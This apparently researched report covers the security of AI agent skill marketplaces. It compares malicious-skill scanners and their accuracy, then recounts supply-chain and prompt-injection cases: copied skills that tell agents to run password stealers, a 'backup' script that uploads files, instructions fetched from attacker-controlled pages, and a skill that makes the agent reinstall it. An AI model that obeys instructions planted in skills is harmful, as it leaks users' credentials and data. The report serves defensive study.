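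The researchers started with 8,153 skill-repository pairs in which both Cisco's Skill Scanner, at high or critical severity, and their own analyzer, built on GPT-5.3, had flagged the skill. They drew a random sample of 3,000 pairs and were able to copy the repositories for 2,887. They then used a language model to compare each skill with the project's documentation and code, and to assess whether the project itself looked malicious. Only 15 of the 2,887 pairs remained suspicious.

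That is 0.52% of the flagged pairs. It is not the share of all skills that are malicious, and it excludes any malicious skills that the two scanners missed. It also can't be used to correct ClawHub's 46.8%, because the study left out ClawHub's skills, which have no GitHub project to compare them with.

An attacker could also fool the method fairly easily by writing a convincing project around a bad skill. To save money, the researchers showed the model at most 200 lines of the skill's instructions and the project's README, plus 100 lines from each of up to three other files. Two researchers checked a random sample by hand and judged all 18 repositories still available to be benign, but with so few, the true share of bad ones could be as high as 15%. Even so, the study suggests that most flags on skills.sh and SkillsDirectory don't point to attacks.

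Scanners also disagree with each other, which is another reason to doubt their results. Holzbauer and colleagues compared five scanners on 27,111 skills from skills.sh. At least one scanner flagged 8,402 of the skills, but only 33 were flagged by all five. Koc and colleagues found similar disagreement on ClawHub, where 82% of the skills flagged by any of three scanners were flagged by only one.

### What harmless skills are able to do

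Pandey and colleagues measured what skills could do separately from intent. A language model estimated that half of their 6,309 listings could run commands, 35% could read files, 31% could change files, 31% could send data over the network, and 13% could access passwords or keys. Seven in ten had at least one ability the researchers classed as elevated.

They also scored each listing's exposure, meaning how serious the consequences of those abilities could be. Of the 1,621 listings with high or critical exposure, 1,306 had a benign verdict. A reviewer who looks only for malice will pass these skills, usually correctly, but someone who installs one still takes on the exposure. If the agent later reads a hostile email or web page, the attacker could use the skill's abilities.

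Combinations of abilities are more informative than single ones. Of the 6,309 listings, 397 could both reach credentials and send data out, and 628 had all three things prompt injection needs to steal information: access to private data, contact with untrusted content and a way to send data out. Pandey and colleagues suggest that marketplaces send such skills to human reviewers, which seems practical because there are few enough to read by hand.

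These figures come from a scanner that the researchers' own company, Metano Labs, builds and operates, and nobody outside the company has evaluated it. When the researchers rescanned 89 listings, 84% of the verdicts stayed the same. In their best check, which looked for missed attacks, reviewers read in full 140 randomly chosen listings that the scanner had judged benign. They found no threat in any of them, so probably no more than about 2% of the skills it passes are malicious. The researchers have not yet published what share of its flags are correct.

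### How scanners examine a skill

Signature scanning compares a skill's files and web addresses with records of known malware. The main example is VirusTotal, which uses around 70 antivirus engines and website reputation services. A match is strong evidence of malware, but new malware may match nothing, and a harmful instruction in plain English has no signature.

Rule-based scanners search for risky patterns, such as a command that downloads a program and runs it, a password written into a script, or a line that tells the agent to ignore its earlier instructions. They give the same answer every time, and in tests by Ou and colleagues they took well under a second per skill. But they cannot account for a skill's purpose, so they can flag legitimate content. An installer has to download programs, and a security lesson may quote the phrases that the rules match.

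Model-based scanners have a language model judge whether a skill's instructions and code fit its advertised task. They are slower, taking roughly 7 to 97 seconds per skill in the same tests, and their results can change with the model used. Many products combine a model with rules.

SkillSpector is one of these combinations. NVIDIA's *Scan Agent Skills Before Installation* says it looks for problems including hidden metadata, overly broad permissions and code that does more than the description states. NVIDIA's *SkillSpector* page presents it as a way to answer "Is this skill safe to install?" But Koc and colleagues found that it flagged a larger share of the skills that ClawHub rated clean (33%) than of those rated malicious (14 of 206, or about 7%). VirusTotal flagged 150 of those 206.

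The reason is that, in ClawHub's setup, SkillSpector examined mainly instructions and stated abilities, while most of the malware was in other files. Its flags on ClawHub are therefore better evidence of what a skill can do than of what its author intended. ClawHub's ratings aren't ground truth either, since a language model produced nearly all of them using the scanner results as input. In 50 of the 206 malicious ratings, no scanner had flagged the skill, and the model relied on other information, such as where the skill came from.

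Ou and colleagues tested SkillSpector on skills with better-established labels: the 157 that Liu and colleagues had confirmed as malicious, and 299 harmless ones. Using a small model, SkillSpector flagged 21% of each group, so its flags did not distinguish malicious skills from harmless ones. A stronger model might well do better.

Scanners can also run a skill in a sandbox and watch what it does. This catches behavior that nobody could predict from the text, but one run covers only part of what a skill can do. Half of the skills in the study by Pandey and colleagues could run commands, but only about one in twelve was seen to do so in its test session. Reading the files turned up signs of malice in 303 listings, and running the skills turned up signs in 44. Only 11 listings showed signs in both.

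### How MalSkillBench was built

To measure a scanner's accuracy, researchers need skills they already know to be malicious or benign. Guo and colleagues assembled 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 benign ones. They recovered 703 of the malicious skills from ClawHub and its mirrors, including some that survived only in the edit history of repositories, and two security researchers checked each of the 703. Another 27 came from the test suites of existing scanners, and the remaining 3,214 are artificial.

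The artificial skills cover types of attack that the real ones do not. Guo and colleagues listed 15 kinds of harm, from stealing passwords to slanting the agent's answers, and several ways to hide each in code, in instructions or across both, which made 108 combinations. For each combination, they used a language model with its safety refusals removed to modify a popular, harmless skill by adding an attack adapted from known malware or prompt injections.

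An agent then ran the resulting skill in a sealed container while monitoring software recorded files, programs and network connections. A skill entered the benchmark only if the intended harm appeared in those records or a second language model judged that it had occurred. If a skill failed, the generating model received an explanation and could try again, up to three times. Two reviewers later examined 300 of the accepted skills and agreed with the label on every one.

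For attacks made only of instructions, Guo and colleagues also accepted a skill into the benchmark if the agent noticed the attack and refused to follow it. That is reasonable for a test of scanners, because a marketplace would want to reject the skill anyway, but it means that some of the instruction attacks in the benchmark failed against the agent they were tested on.

The benign skills are the most downloaded on ClawHub. They had passed the marketplace's own screening, and Guo and colleagues treated them as harmless without checking each one.

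### What the scanners caught

Recall is the share of malicious skills that a scanner flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of benign skills that it flags by mistake. Guo and colleagues tested several scanners in more than one mode, and these are the results for the best-known products:

| Scanner | Method | Recall | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry Skill Scanner, full mode | Rules and a model | 98.4% | 23.4% |
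| Cisco Skill Scanner with a model | Rules and a model | 92.7% | 36.6% |
| Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard | Model | 86.6% | 15.5% |
| Cisco Skill Scanner, rules only | Rules | 35.6% | 9.6% |
| Snyk Agent Scan | Rules | 28.7% | 2.1% |
| VirusTotal | Signatures | 21.6% | 0.1% |

Scanners that use a model catch most attacks but also flag between 15% and 37% of the most popular skills on ClawHub. Scanners without one raise fewer false alarms but miss most of the attacks. Of the three that use a model, AI-Infra-Guard, which ClawHub now uses under the name A.I.G, has the best balance if false alarms matter a lot, and Sentry's full mode is the best if missed attacks matter more.

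These scanners used small, inexpensive models, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. When Ou and colleagues retested AI-Infra-Guard with a still smaller model that can run on a local computer, recall rose to 91% and false alarms to 23%. Their own scanner, SkillLite, reached 87% recall with 5% false alarms using the same local model. It first collects suspicious passages with fixed rules and works out what the skill is for, so the model has less to do at once. This result suggests that scanners can reduce false alarms considerably without a bigger model.

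Older security tools did not work well on skills. Guo and colleagues tested eleven that were built to check ordinary software packages or detect prompt injection. Several caught almost every attack only because they flagged almost every skill, and one marked all 4,000 benign skills as attacks. Combining a code checker with a prompt-injection detector didn't fix this. Rejecting a skill when either tool flagged it added up their false alarms, while requiring both to agree either let most attacks through or still rejected most benign skills.

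### Why code is easier to judge than instructions

A scanner can look for the specific things harmful code has to do, such as opening a particular file or contacting a particular address. Harmful instructions are harder to scan for, because an instruction may be harmful only when it conflicts with what the user wanted. Benign skills also tell the agent what role to play, which programs to run and how to word its answers.

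Scanners in the benchmark were generally worse at catching attacks that used only instructions. AI-Infra-Guard caught about 99% of attacks that used code, alone or together with instructions, but 75% of those that used only instructions. Without a model, Cisco's scanner caught 47% of code-only attacks and 19% of instruction-only attacks. Attacks that slant or falsify the agent's answers were the hardest to spot, and AI-Infra-Guard and Cisco's model-based mode caught about a third of them. Sentry's full mode was the exception, with 97.6% recall on instruction attacks, so the weakness isn't inevitable, but that high recall comes with false alarms.

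Instruction attacks were also harder to make work. About 95% of the code attacks that Guo and colleagues generated passed their test run, compared with 76% of the instruction attacks. The rate fell to 63% for attacks hidden in places such as invisible characters, where both reviewers and the agent may miss an instruction.

Some attacks are visible only when a scanner reads a skill's instructions and code together. Zhao and colleagues describe a demonstration skill for editing presentations. Its instructions require the agent to run a backup script on the finished file, which seems prudent, and the script uploads a file to a server, as many legitimate scripts do. A scanner has to read both to detect that the "backup" sends the user's presentation to a stranger.

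Their scanner, SCS, handles this by using a language model to translate each instruction into a simple program step, such as "read this file" or "send this data". It links those steps to the skill's real code and traces where the data goes. Fixed rules then determine whether a path is dangerous, for example when private data reaches an outside address, which gives the model less influence on the verdict. Across five models, between 92.5% and 94.5% of the translated steps were fully correct.

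### Why real attacks alone make a poor test

A scanner's recall on malicious skills that attackers have actually published can differ widely from its recall on the whole benchmark. VirusTotal caught 88% of the 703 published skills, but 21.6% of the malicious skills in the whole benchmark. Snyk's recall was also higher on the published skills (77% against 29%), while AI-Infra-Guard's was lower (74% against 87%). A buyer who saw only the results on published skills would think VirusTotal one of the best skill scanners available.

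The real attacks are too similar to support that conclusion. Two accounts published 81% of them, and 86% used the same trick of a fake prerequisite. VirusTotal caught 99% of the skills that delivered that kind of malware, but only 9% of the real skills that stole credentials directly and 17% of those that sent off the user's data. If the next campaign works differently, the 88% will be a poor guide to how VirusTotal performs.

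The artificial attacks have the opposite problem because they are spread almost evenly over the 108 combinations, unlike real attacks. VirusTotal's 21.6% therefore measures how much of the range of possible attacks it covers. VirusTotal would probably do much better in a marketplace that faced another ClawHavoc.

### What happens with 100,000 submissions

Half the skills in the benchmark are malicious, whereas in a marketplace hardly any are. This changes what a flag means. Suppose that developers submit 100,000 skills and 160 are malicious, which is the rate that Liu and colleagues confirmed. If the benchmark rates held, each scanner would produce these results:

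| Scanner | Malicious skills caught, of 160 | Harmless skills flagged, of 99,840 | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry, full mode | 157 | 23,400 | 0.7% |
| Cisco with a model | 148 | 36,600 | 0.4% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 139 | 15,500 | 0.9% |
| Snyk | 46 | 2,000 | 2% |
| VirusTotal | 35 | 100 | 26% |

The last column is the scanner's precision. If *p* is the share of submissions that are malicious, *r* is the recall and *f* is the false-alarm rate, then

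precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

Sentry's precision here is 0.984 × 0.0016 divided by (0.984 × 0.0016 + 0.234 × 0.9984), or about 0.7%. Its precision in the benchmark was 80.5%, only because a larger share of the skills there were malicious. If 12% of submissions were malicious, as in Koi's first audit of ClawHub, about 36% of Sentry's flags would be right.

A marketplace that automatically rejected everything Sentry flagged would turn away almost a quarter of honest developers. Sentry is much more useful for choosing which skills people should review. Only about three of the roughly 76,000 skills it passed would be malicious. Reviewers would still have around 23,500 skills to examine, which at ten minutes each would take one person 3,900 hours, or roughly two years of full-time work. VirusTotal's flags are reliable enough to justify blocking a skill until someone has reviewed it,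 but on these numbers VirusTotal would miss 125 of the 160 malicious skills.

The benchmark rates may not carry over to real submissions, where they could prove too high or too low. VirusTotal's false-alarm rate is probably too low. The benign skills in the benchmark had already passed ClawHub's screening, which included VirusTotal, so that screening had likely removed many of the skills VirusTotal would have flagged. In the data Koc and colleagues analyzed, VirusTotal flagged 4.4% of the skills that ClawHub rated clean. At that rate, it would flag about 4,400 harmless skills in the example instead of 100, although some of those clean ratings may be wrong.

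The benchmark may be too harsh on scanners that use a model. Its benign skills are the most popular ones, and Pandey and colleagues found that popular skills tend to have more exposure, which gives a scanner more to flag. About half the listings in their sample had no exposure. Many were just written advice, which should be easier to pass.

Recall could easily be worse in practice. Attackers can run the public scanners on their own skills and revise the skills until the scanners flag nothing. A scan before listing also can't catch harmful changes made after approval.

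Zhao and colleagues provide a rare comparison between a benchmark and a real marketplace. On their balanced test set of 234 skills, SCS wrongly flagged about 24% of the benign ones. On ClawHub, it flagged 2,473 of 66,157 skills. The researchers ran each flagged skill in a test environment, reviewed the evidence by hand and confirmed 627 as malicious. The false-alarm rate on ClawHub was therefore about 3%, far lower than on the benchmark, although about three-quarters of the flags were wrong.

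## Whether an installed skill is the one that was approved

Even a flawless review covers only the files the reviewers saw. It protects a user if the same files arrive on that user's computer and nothing outside them changes what the skill does. Programmers have good tools for the first condition, but skill marketplaces have only partly adopted them. The second condition is harder to meet.

### Hashes, pins, lockfiles, signatures and provenance

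Suppose that reviewers approve version 1.2 of the invoice skill. The simplest way to identify what they approved is a content hash, a short string that a program calculates from the files. Changing one character of `extract.py` produces a different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash if the hashing method is modern. If the marketplace publishes the hash and the harness recalculates it after the download, a match shows that the files are identical to the approved ones, but not who wrote them. The check gives no protection if an attacker can replace the published hash along with the files, or if the harness never compares the hashes.

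A pinned commit applies the same idea to a git repository. Git gives every saved state of a project, called a commit, a 40-character identifier calculated from its contents and history. A marketplace can record that identifier instead of a branch name, a label that the repository's owner can move to newer files at any time. The pin covers the repository's contents but not anything the skill downloads later.

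A lockfile lists every package that a project has installed, with its exact version and, in the better designs, a hash, so that anyone who installs from the list later gets the same packages. Without hashes, that person relies on the registry never to supply different files under the same version number. If the first installation included a bad package, installing from the lockfile will reproduce it.

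A digital signature also links the files to a publisher. The publisher signs the hash with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the secret key signed exactly these files. NVIDIA signs the skills in its catalog, and each signature covers every file and subfolder. To check a signature, a user downloads NVIDIA's certificate, installs a verification program and runs a command. NVIDIA's sample command includes an option to ignore unsigned files, so the check would presumably still succeed if someone added a file after signing. NVIDIA describes its signing as an experiment, and few others sign their skills. The security company HiddenLayer wrote in June 2026 that skills are not cryptographically signed and rarely get a proper review. A signature cannot show that the publisher is honest or that nobody has stolen the key, and an old version with a known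 flaw keeps its valid signature.

A provenance record describes how a skill's files were produced, including the repository, the commit and the automated process that packaged them. It matters when the published package could differ from the source code that people read. Even an accurate record can mislead. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* describes an attacker who published a package whose public source was harmless, but the publishing process picked up a different file that the attacker had uploaded by hand. A record that this process had published the package would have been true, and someone would have had to read the steps of the process to see the problem.

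These tools can confirm that an installed skill is the one a reviewer approved. They don't show that the skill is safe, because the reviewer may have been mistaken.

### A new version

The same attacker ran a larger operation on skills.sh. On 2 July 2026, the attacker copied the entire source code of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, into a GitHub organization with a nearly identical name. By 5 July, the copied skills had begun to be installed through skills.sh and were still identical to the originals. On 11 July, the attacker added a setup document with instructions for agents to download and run a program that stole passwords and keys. The skills were already eighth on the site's trending list that day, and six of them had a combined 46,600 installations.

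By 1 August, the installation count for the whole family of skills had passed 1.7 million, with up to about 300,000 for individual skills. Many of the skills refer to one another and came from one repository, so one user could account for several installations. Zenity Labs does not know how many people the attacker reached.

A pin would have helped anyone whose marketplace had approved the 5 July files, because the harness would have kept installing those. It would not have helped someone whose reviewers first looked on 12 July and missed the new setup document. It was easy to miss because the main skill files still described ordinary tasks and sent the agent to it only when the agent needed to install or start Paperclip.

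The attacker also published two packages on PyPI, the main registry for Python code. An outside researcher and an Amazon scanning service caught the first in under two hours, and the same researcher caught the second within an hour. But the altered skills stayed up for 22 days. PyPI stores every release as a separate file, which security companies can scan when it appears, whereas the contents of a repository on skills.sh can change after it is listed. Vercel's automatic review of changed skills, if it was running in July, did not get the altered skills removed.

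### A new owner

A skill can also change hands without anyone telling its users. When a developer renames a GitHub account, GitHub redirects the old address, but someone else may be able to register the old name and create a repository at that address. A marketplace that lists only the address will then send people to the new owner's files.

Holzbauer and colleagues found seven abandoned repositories open to this kind of takeover, with 121 listed skills behind them, 77 on skills.sh and 44 on SkillsDirectory. The skills were not popular, partly because GitHub permanently retires the names of repositories that pass a certain level of use. On skills.sh, the median affected skill had 25 downloads and the most downloaded had 2,032. Seven is a minimum, because the researchers had to register test accounts by hand and checked only repositories with at least five stars. They have kept the account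 names so that nobody else can take them.

The security company AIR later reported much higher figures in *Plugin4Shell*, with takeovers of this kind affecting 925 skills used by 134,000 agents. AIR sells a managed marketplace, so it has an interest in reporting large numbers. It also counts agents, while Holzbauer and colleagues count downloads.

Stealing an account or breaking into a repository has the same effect. IT之家's *速查：专盯AI Skills的新型攻击肆虐网络，超480个开源仓库沦陷* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes TrojanPony, AIR's name for a campaign in which attackers published "enhanced" copies of popular skills. By 26 November, AIR had connected 487 repositories to the campaign, including 20 legitimate developers' repositories that the attackers had compromised.

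Pinning a skill to its approved commit works well against a new owner, who cannot produce different files with the same commit identifier. A harness that checks the pin should refuse to install the changed files and show the user an error message.

### Instructions fetched at run time

In June 2026, AIR demonstrated a change that no pin or signature on the skill could catch. It built a skill advertised as a way to make landing pages with a Google design tool. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the skill contained no setup instructions of its own and told the agent to follow the documentation at an outside address that AIR controlled. At first the address led to the tool's real documentation. Every scanner AIR tried passed the skill, including Cisco's, NVIDIA's and those that skills.sh uses.

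AIR got the skill into a popular repository with about 36,000 GitHub stars and advertised it on Instagram to marketers and designers. Once people had installed it, AIR replaced the page. The new version contained an instruction for agents to run a script, which sent AIR the user's email address and did nothing else. The skill's files did not change after they passed the scans.

AIR says the skill reached about 26,000 agents, but The Hacker News notes that nobody has independently confirmed the figure. The method is not in doubt. In *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, Hoppe (2026) followed the traces the test left on GitHub, including the request to add the skill, the review and the file.

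The most reliable fix is to put the documentation in the skill's folder, where reviewers can read it and a hash covers it, and to reject skills that take instructions from elsewhere. Anthropic's directory already has such a rule. However, the copied documentation goes out of date, and the skill needs a new release and review whenever the documented product changes. A harness could instead record a hash of the approved page and stop if the page changed, but most of the alarms would be false because web pages often change in minor ways, such as a date or a menu.

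### Packages that the reviewers never opened

Many skills install ordinary software packages before they run. A single skill may use PyPI for Python code, npm for JavaScript and a third registry for system tools. Each package can require others, and unless the skill's author fixed the versions, the registry supplies the newest ones available at installation.

The July campaign used this route too. A skill that imitated Browser Use, another AI tool, told agents to install a package from PyPI that contained the malicious code. To a reviewer reading the skill, the instruction looked like normal setup. Even an unregistered package name can be dangerous, because models sometimes invent names when they write scripts, and an attacker who notices one that comes up often can publish a malicious package under it.

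Reviewers can require each skill to include a lockfile with hashes for everything it installs, and then scan the whole list. They would have far more to read, although many skills will share packages. The lockfile also keeps a package at the same version after somebody finds a flaw in it, so the skill's author has to keep issuing updates.

### Plugin4Shell

All of this assumes that the harness checks what it installs. In September 2026 AIR disclosed a flaw it called Plugin4Shell in four leading coding agents. The agents requested the pinned commit but did not confirm that the files they received matched it. Someone who controlled a plugin's repository could therefore supply different code, and the plugin would still appear to be at the pinned commit.

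Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) compared AIR's account with the vendors' own pages on 27 September:

| Agent | Status on 27 September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | Fixed in version 2.1.179, released on 16 June |
| OpenAI Codex | Fixed in version 0.146.0; AIR confirmed the fix on 12 August |
| GitHub Copilot | No fix reported |
| Gemini CLI | No fix planned, because Google is retiring the product for most users |

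*Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) describes the repair as a single added line that compares the installed files with the pin and stops if they differ. AIR points out that a marketplace could block one form of the attack by accepting only certain code hosts, but the comparison has to happen inside the agent.

Users were unlikely to learn about the flaw from the vendors. Anthropic did not mention it in the release notes for the fixed version, according to Digital Matters, and GitHub's documentation described pinned plugins as immune to this sort of change. By 18 September, none of the four vendors had published an advisory, and the flaw had no CVE number, the standard identifier companies use to search their computers for known vulnerabilities.

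### Fixed versions and retired names

Older registries have already dealt with much of this. npm never lets a publisher reuse a version number, even after deleting that version, and PyPI does the same with file names. "Version 1.2" therefore always refers to the same files, unless they have been deleted.

Go, a programming language developed at Google, goes further with a public checksum database. When a programmer downloads a version of a package, Go's tools calculate its hash, compare it with the one in the database, and save it in the project's lockfile. The database is a log that its operators can add to but cannot rewrite without leaving evidence. This means neither the package's author nor the site that hosts it can change a published version without being detected. The same design would work for skills, and it would have exposed a Plugin4Shell substitution because the tool checks the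 files it received.

These protections have drawbacks. To guarantee fixed versions, a marketplace has to store the files itself, as ClawHub does, and accept the expense and legal responsibility of hosting them. Holzbauer and colleagues recommended this change to the marketplaces they found exposed. Skill authors must issue a new version even to correct a typo, and if they publish a password by accident, deleting the version won't remove existing copies. Organizations also have to keep private skills out of lookups to a public database, because each lookup reveals the skill's name.

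Retiring names permanently would stop attackers from re-registering the names of abandoned repositories. PyPI has allowed people to register the names of deleted projects, which lets a newcomer inherit the old project's users. Holding a name for a fixed period before releasing it isn't much better, because an attacker can wait. But if names are never reused, good ones run out, and an honest developer who wants to revive a dead project has to choose another. Permanent retirement also doesn't stop attackers from registering a name first. According to The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale*, Zenity found hundreds of empty package names that someone had reserved, apparently for later attacks.

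### Waiting before an update

Some package managers can now ignore a new version for a set period, often 24 to 72 hours, so that someone else has time to find any malware. This helps only if someone is examining new versions as they come out. A one-day wait would have protected users from both of the attacker's PyPI packages. On skills.sh, even a two-week wait would have failed, because the altered skills were up for 22 days before anyone reported them.

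Waiting also postpones security fixes. It is worthwhile for a given update if

*m* × *c* > *s* × *e*,

where *m* is the chance that the update is malicious, *c* the chance that someone catches it during the wait, *s* the chance that the update fixes a security flaw, and *e* the chance that an attacker uses that flaw against this user before the wait ends. (This treats both kinds of attack as equally harmful.) Suppose, with invented numbers, that one update in 2,000 is malicious and scanners catch 90% of those within two days, while one update in 50 fixes a flaw that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being used against the user in that time. The left side is 0.00045 and the right side 0.00002, so waiting is better by a factor of more than 20. If attackers are already exploiting the flaw widely and *e* rises to 5%, the right side becomes 0.001 and waiting is the worse choice.

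A short delay therefore makes sense as the default for skills, since many are just written advice that seldom needs urgent fixes. It makes less sense for the harness. Claude Code users who put off version 2.1.179 because its notes listed nothing important left their pins unprotected. Urgent fixes to skills should be exempt from the delay, but the marketplace should decide which fixes qualify, because attackers would label their own updates urgent if authors could make that decision.

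### Consent when permissions grow

An update may need more access than the version the user agreed to. An invoice skill might at first read only one folder and later need the password to the company's accounting system. Many harnesses install such an update without notifying the user because they record consent under the skill's name alone. A safer harness would keep running the old version until the user or an administrator approved the added access.

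This works only for permissions that the harness enforces. Skill authors often leave their declared tools blank or incomplete, so comparing two declarations will miss a lot. The July attack needed no new permission because the agents could already run commands, and the attacker only had to change which commands the skill specified. Extra requests add to the number that users approve without reading, so a harness should probably save them for a few serious changes, such as access to a new password, a new outside address, or a hook that runs without the model.

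### Withdrawing a skill that people already have

Vercel and GitHub removed the Paperclip copies within 12 hours of Zenity's report. This stopped new installations from those listings, but The Next Web notes that anyone who had already installed a skill from them had to remove it by hand. Deleting the folder may not be enough, because Zenity also found a skill that directed the agent to rewrite its own standing instructions so that the agent would reinstall the skill after a deletion.

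Malicious skills can also survive as copies on other sites. Of the 487 TrojanPony repositories, 413 were surviving forks of malicious skills, copies that GitHub users had made under their own accounts. One of the campaign's skills was still listed on skills.sh on 26 November, and IT之家 reports that its page showed a pass for all three security audits.

A withdrawal reaches installed copies only if the harness checks for it. The harness could regularly download a signed list of the hashes of withdrawn skills, disable any installed skill that matched, and tell the user why. Pinning a version must not override this list. When a publisher "yanks" a faulty release on PyPI, installers skip it unless the user has pinned that exact version. This exception is sensible when the release has an ordinary bug, but it would be dangerous if the release stole passwords.

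Hashes find only exact copies, so an attacker can evade the list by changing a comma in a fork. A marketplace that can disable skills remotely can also break a customer's work by mistake, or under pressure from a competitor or a government. Companies may reasonably want their own administrators to confirm each withdrawal, even though this adds some delay. Disabling a skill does not recover data it has already sent. If the malicious program ran, Zenity advises treating the agent and its computer as compromised, and the owner also has to replace every password and key that the program could have read.

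## What app stores show about curation, and who decides what is listed

Skill marketplaces are too new to show how curation, the selection and review of what a store lists, affects safety over many years. Phone and browser stores have done this for more than fifteen years. Their record suggests that review can substantially lower the share of bad software, but many bad items still get through and often stay listed for more than a year.

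### Where unwanted Android apps came from

*How Did That Get In My Phone?* (Kotzias, Caballero and Bilge, 2020) is the most useful comparison of app sources, but its data are old. It used a security company's records from 12 million Android devices between June and September 2019. The records often showed which program had installed an app, so the researchers could trace the app to Google Play, another store or a browser. They called an app unwanted if at least four antivirus engines flagged it. About 40% of the unwanted files were malware, and the rest were lesser nuisances such as aggressive advertising.

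| Source | Share of all installations | Share of unwanted installations | Share of the source's app files that were unwanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Play | 87.2% | 67.5% | 0.6% |
| Alternative stores | 5.7% | 10.4% | 3.2% |
| Package installers, mostly used by hand | 0.7% | 10.5% | 2.4% |
| Software preloaded by phone makers and carriers | 0.4% | 6.0% | 1.2% |
| Backups and copies from an old phone | 2.0% | 4.8% | 0.9% |
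| Web browsers | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 3.8% |

The last column counts each app file once, however many people installed it. By that measure, alternative stores were about five times as risky as Google Play. Per installation, calculated from the other two columns, they were about 2.4 times as risky.

Google Play had a lower rate of unwanted installations than any other large source, but it delivered two-thirds of all unwanted installations because nearly everyone used it. A successful skill marketplace could likewise deliver most unwanted skills even if its review was useful.

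These figures also allow a rough estimate of what an "official store only" rule could achieve. If every app had arrived through Google Play at Play's rate per installation, unwanted installations would have fallen by about 23%. The actual reduction may have been smaller, since attackers shut out elsewhere would have tried harder to get into Play. The estimate also gives equal weight to apps that show annoying advertisements and apps that steal bank passwords.

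Among alternative app stores, about 0.7% of the files from Amazon's were unwanted, compared with 11.7% from Huawei's. An alternative store can therefore be nearly as safe as the official one, but users can't assume that all of them are.

The study does not prove that review caused these differences, because people who use other stores may want different kinds of apps. The researchers also had antivirus reports for only 13% of the files and treated the rest as harmless, so the true rates were probably higher.

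### What rejection counts can show

Newer official figures are mostly counts of rejections. Apple's *The App Store stopped over $2.2 billion in potentially fraudulent transactions* (2026) reports that reviewers evaluated more than 9.1 million submissions in 2025 and rejected over 2 million, or about 22%. The reasons included privacy violations (443,000) and spam, copying or misleading users (371,000). Apple also removed nearly 59,000 apps that had changed after approval, such as calculators or puzzle games that their developers later turned into tools for fraud. Even a store with far more resources than any skill marketplace therefore has to deal with changes after approval.

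Google blocked 1.75 million apps from Play in 2025 for breaking its policies, down from 2.36 million in 2024, and banned more than 80,000 developer accounts. Engadget's *Google Play used AI to help block 1.75 million bad apps* reports that Google credits its defenses with discouraging attackers. Apple's rejections rose from 1.9 million over the same period, which heise online's *Apple on App Store fraud numbers* presents as a sign of growing danger. These counts don't show whether either store became safer, because they leave out the bad apps that reviewers missed.

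### How long bad browser extensions stay listed

Browser extensions are a closer match for skills than phone apps are, because they can work inside websites where the user is already logged in. *What is in the Chrome Web Store?* (Hsu, Tran and Fass, 2024) studied 10,426 extensions that Google removed as malware between July 2020 and May 2023. They were removed an average of 380 days after their last update, and one had lasted eight and a half years. The extensions' user counts add up to 280 million, although someone with two of them counts twice.

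Users' ratings did not reveal which extensions were malicious. About half of the malicious ones had no ratings, and the rest had a median rating of 4.997 out of 5, almost the same as for harmless extensions. The 380-day average covers only malware that Google eventually found.

Google replied that less than 1% of extensions contain malware, according to Techzine's *‘Substantial risk of malicious extensions in Chrome Web Store’*. That is compatible with the study's findings, because a small share of more than 100,000 extensions can still reach millions of people. *Did I Vet You Before?* (2024) also found that 59% of the rule-breaking extensions Google removed had been in the store for over a year, and at most 13% were removed within a month.

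More recent data suggest that removal is still slow, at least at Microsoft's store for its Edge browser. *Two Heads are Better Than One* (Chaudhry, Dalla Valle and Fass, 2026) compared extensions listed in both the Chrome and Edge stores up to March 2025. The researchers found 11 malicious extensions still available for Edge an average of 551 days after Google had removed the Chrome versions as malware. In December 2025 they reported seven extensions to Microsoft, which removed five within a day. The delay therefore seems to have come mainly from Microsoft failing to notice the extensions.

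### Where the comparison with skills breaks down

Skill marketplaces share several weaknesses with these older stores, including unknown publishers, copies of popular products and fake popularity. The main difference is that a reviewer's mistake can do more damage in a skill marketplace. Android runs each app in a sandbox, a restricted area that normally prevents a malicious game, for example, from opening a banking app's files. Apps also need permission to use the camera or contacts. Many skills run with all of the agent's permissions, so a similar mistake could expose everything the agent can reach. A skill marketplace would have to miss fewer attacks than an app store to give the same protection.

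The sandbox also helps reviewers. A Chrome extension must declare the browser functions it wants to use, and the browser blocks it from using any others. Hsu and colleagues found that malicious extensions requested a median of four permissions, compared with one for harmless extensions. The tool list in a skill's header does not restrict the skill to the tools listed.

Phone and browser makers can also enforce some rules that skill marketplaces can only state. The newest format for Chrome extensions requires developers to include all of an extension's resources in the package that Google reviews. A ban on fetching instructions is harder to enforce for an agent, because it reads outside pages as part of its normal work. Android rejects an update unless the developer signed it with the same key as the installed version, which would stop someone who took over an abandoned name without getting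 the key.

Skills contain instructions as well as code. One model might ask the user before following an instruction that another might follow immediately, so testing a skill with one model does not establish how it will behave with another. However, many skills are short enough for a reviewer to read in full, which is rarely true of apps.

Bad software still reaches devices that have a sandbox and an official store. Kotzias and colleagues found at least one unwanted app on 18.3% of the devices they studied over four months, slightly above the 15% that an earlier study found on a large company's Windows computers. However, they measured how often people encountered unwanted apps, not how much damage the apps did, and a sandbox mainly limits damage. The app-store evidence therefore applies best to skills that run in a similarly restricted environment.

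### What curation costs

Apple's 9.1 million submissions average about 25,000 a day. If people spent ten minutes on each, review would take about 1.5 million hours a year, the work of roughly 750 full-time reviewers. Apple uses both human reviewers and machine learning, and says AI development tools are driving a surge in submissions. Skills are even easier to produce than apps. Review also delays security fixes.

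Reviewers also reject harmless software, but stores publish little about how often. Apple's annual figures exclude rejections it later reversed. Chaudhry and colleagues found hundreds of Chrome extensions that disappeared in mass removals and returned within days. Their developers may have fixed a problem quickly, or Google may have reversed its decision. Outsiders often can't tell, because 72% of removed Chrome extensions have no published reason, and developers may have withdrawn some of those themselves.

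Small publishers find identity checks and paperwork harder to justify. About 64% of Chrome extensions have fewer than 100 users, and skills written for a handful of colleagues are probably common too. Google is extending developer verification beyond Play to the wider Android system, with a special account that lets students and hobbyists skip the full checks if they distribute an app to only a limited number of devices. This seems a sensible compromise, and skill marketplaces could adopt it by limiting how many people can install an unverified publisher's skills.

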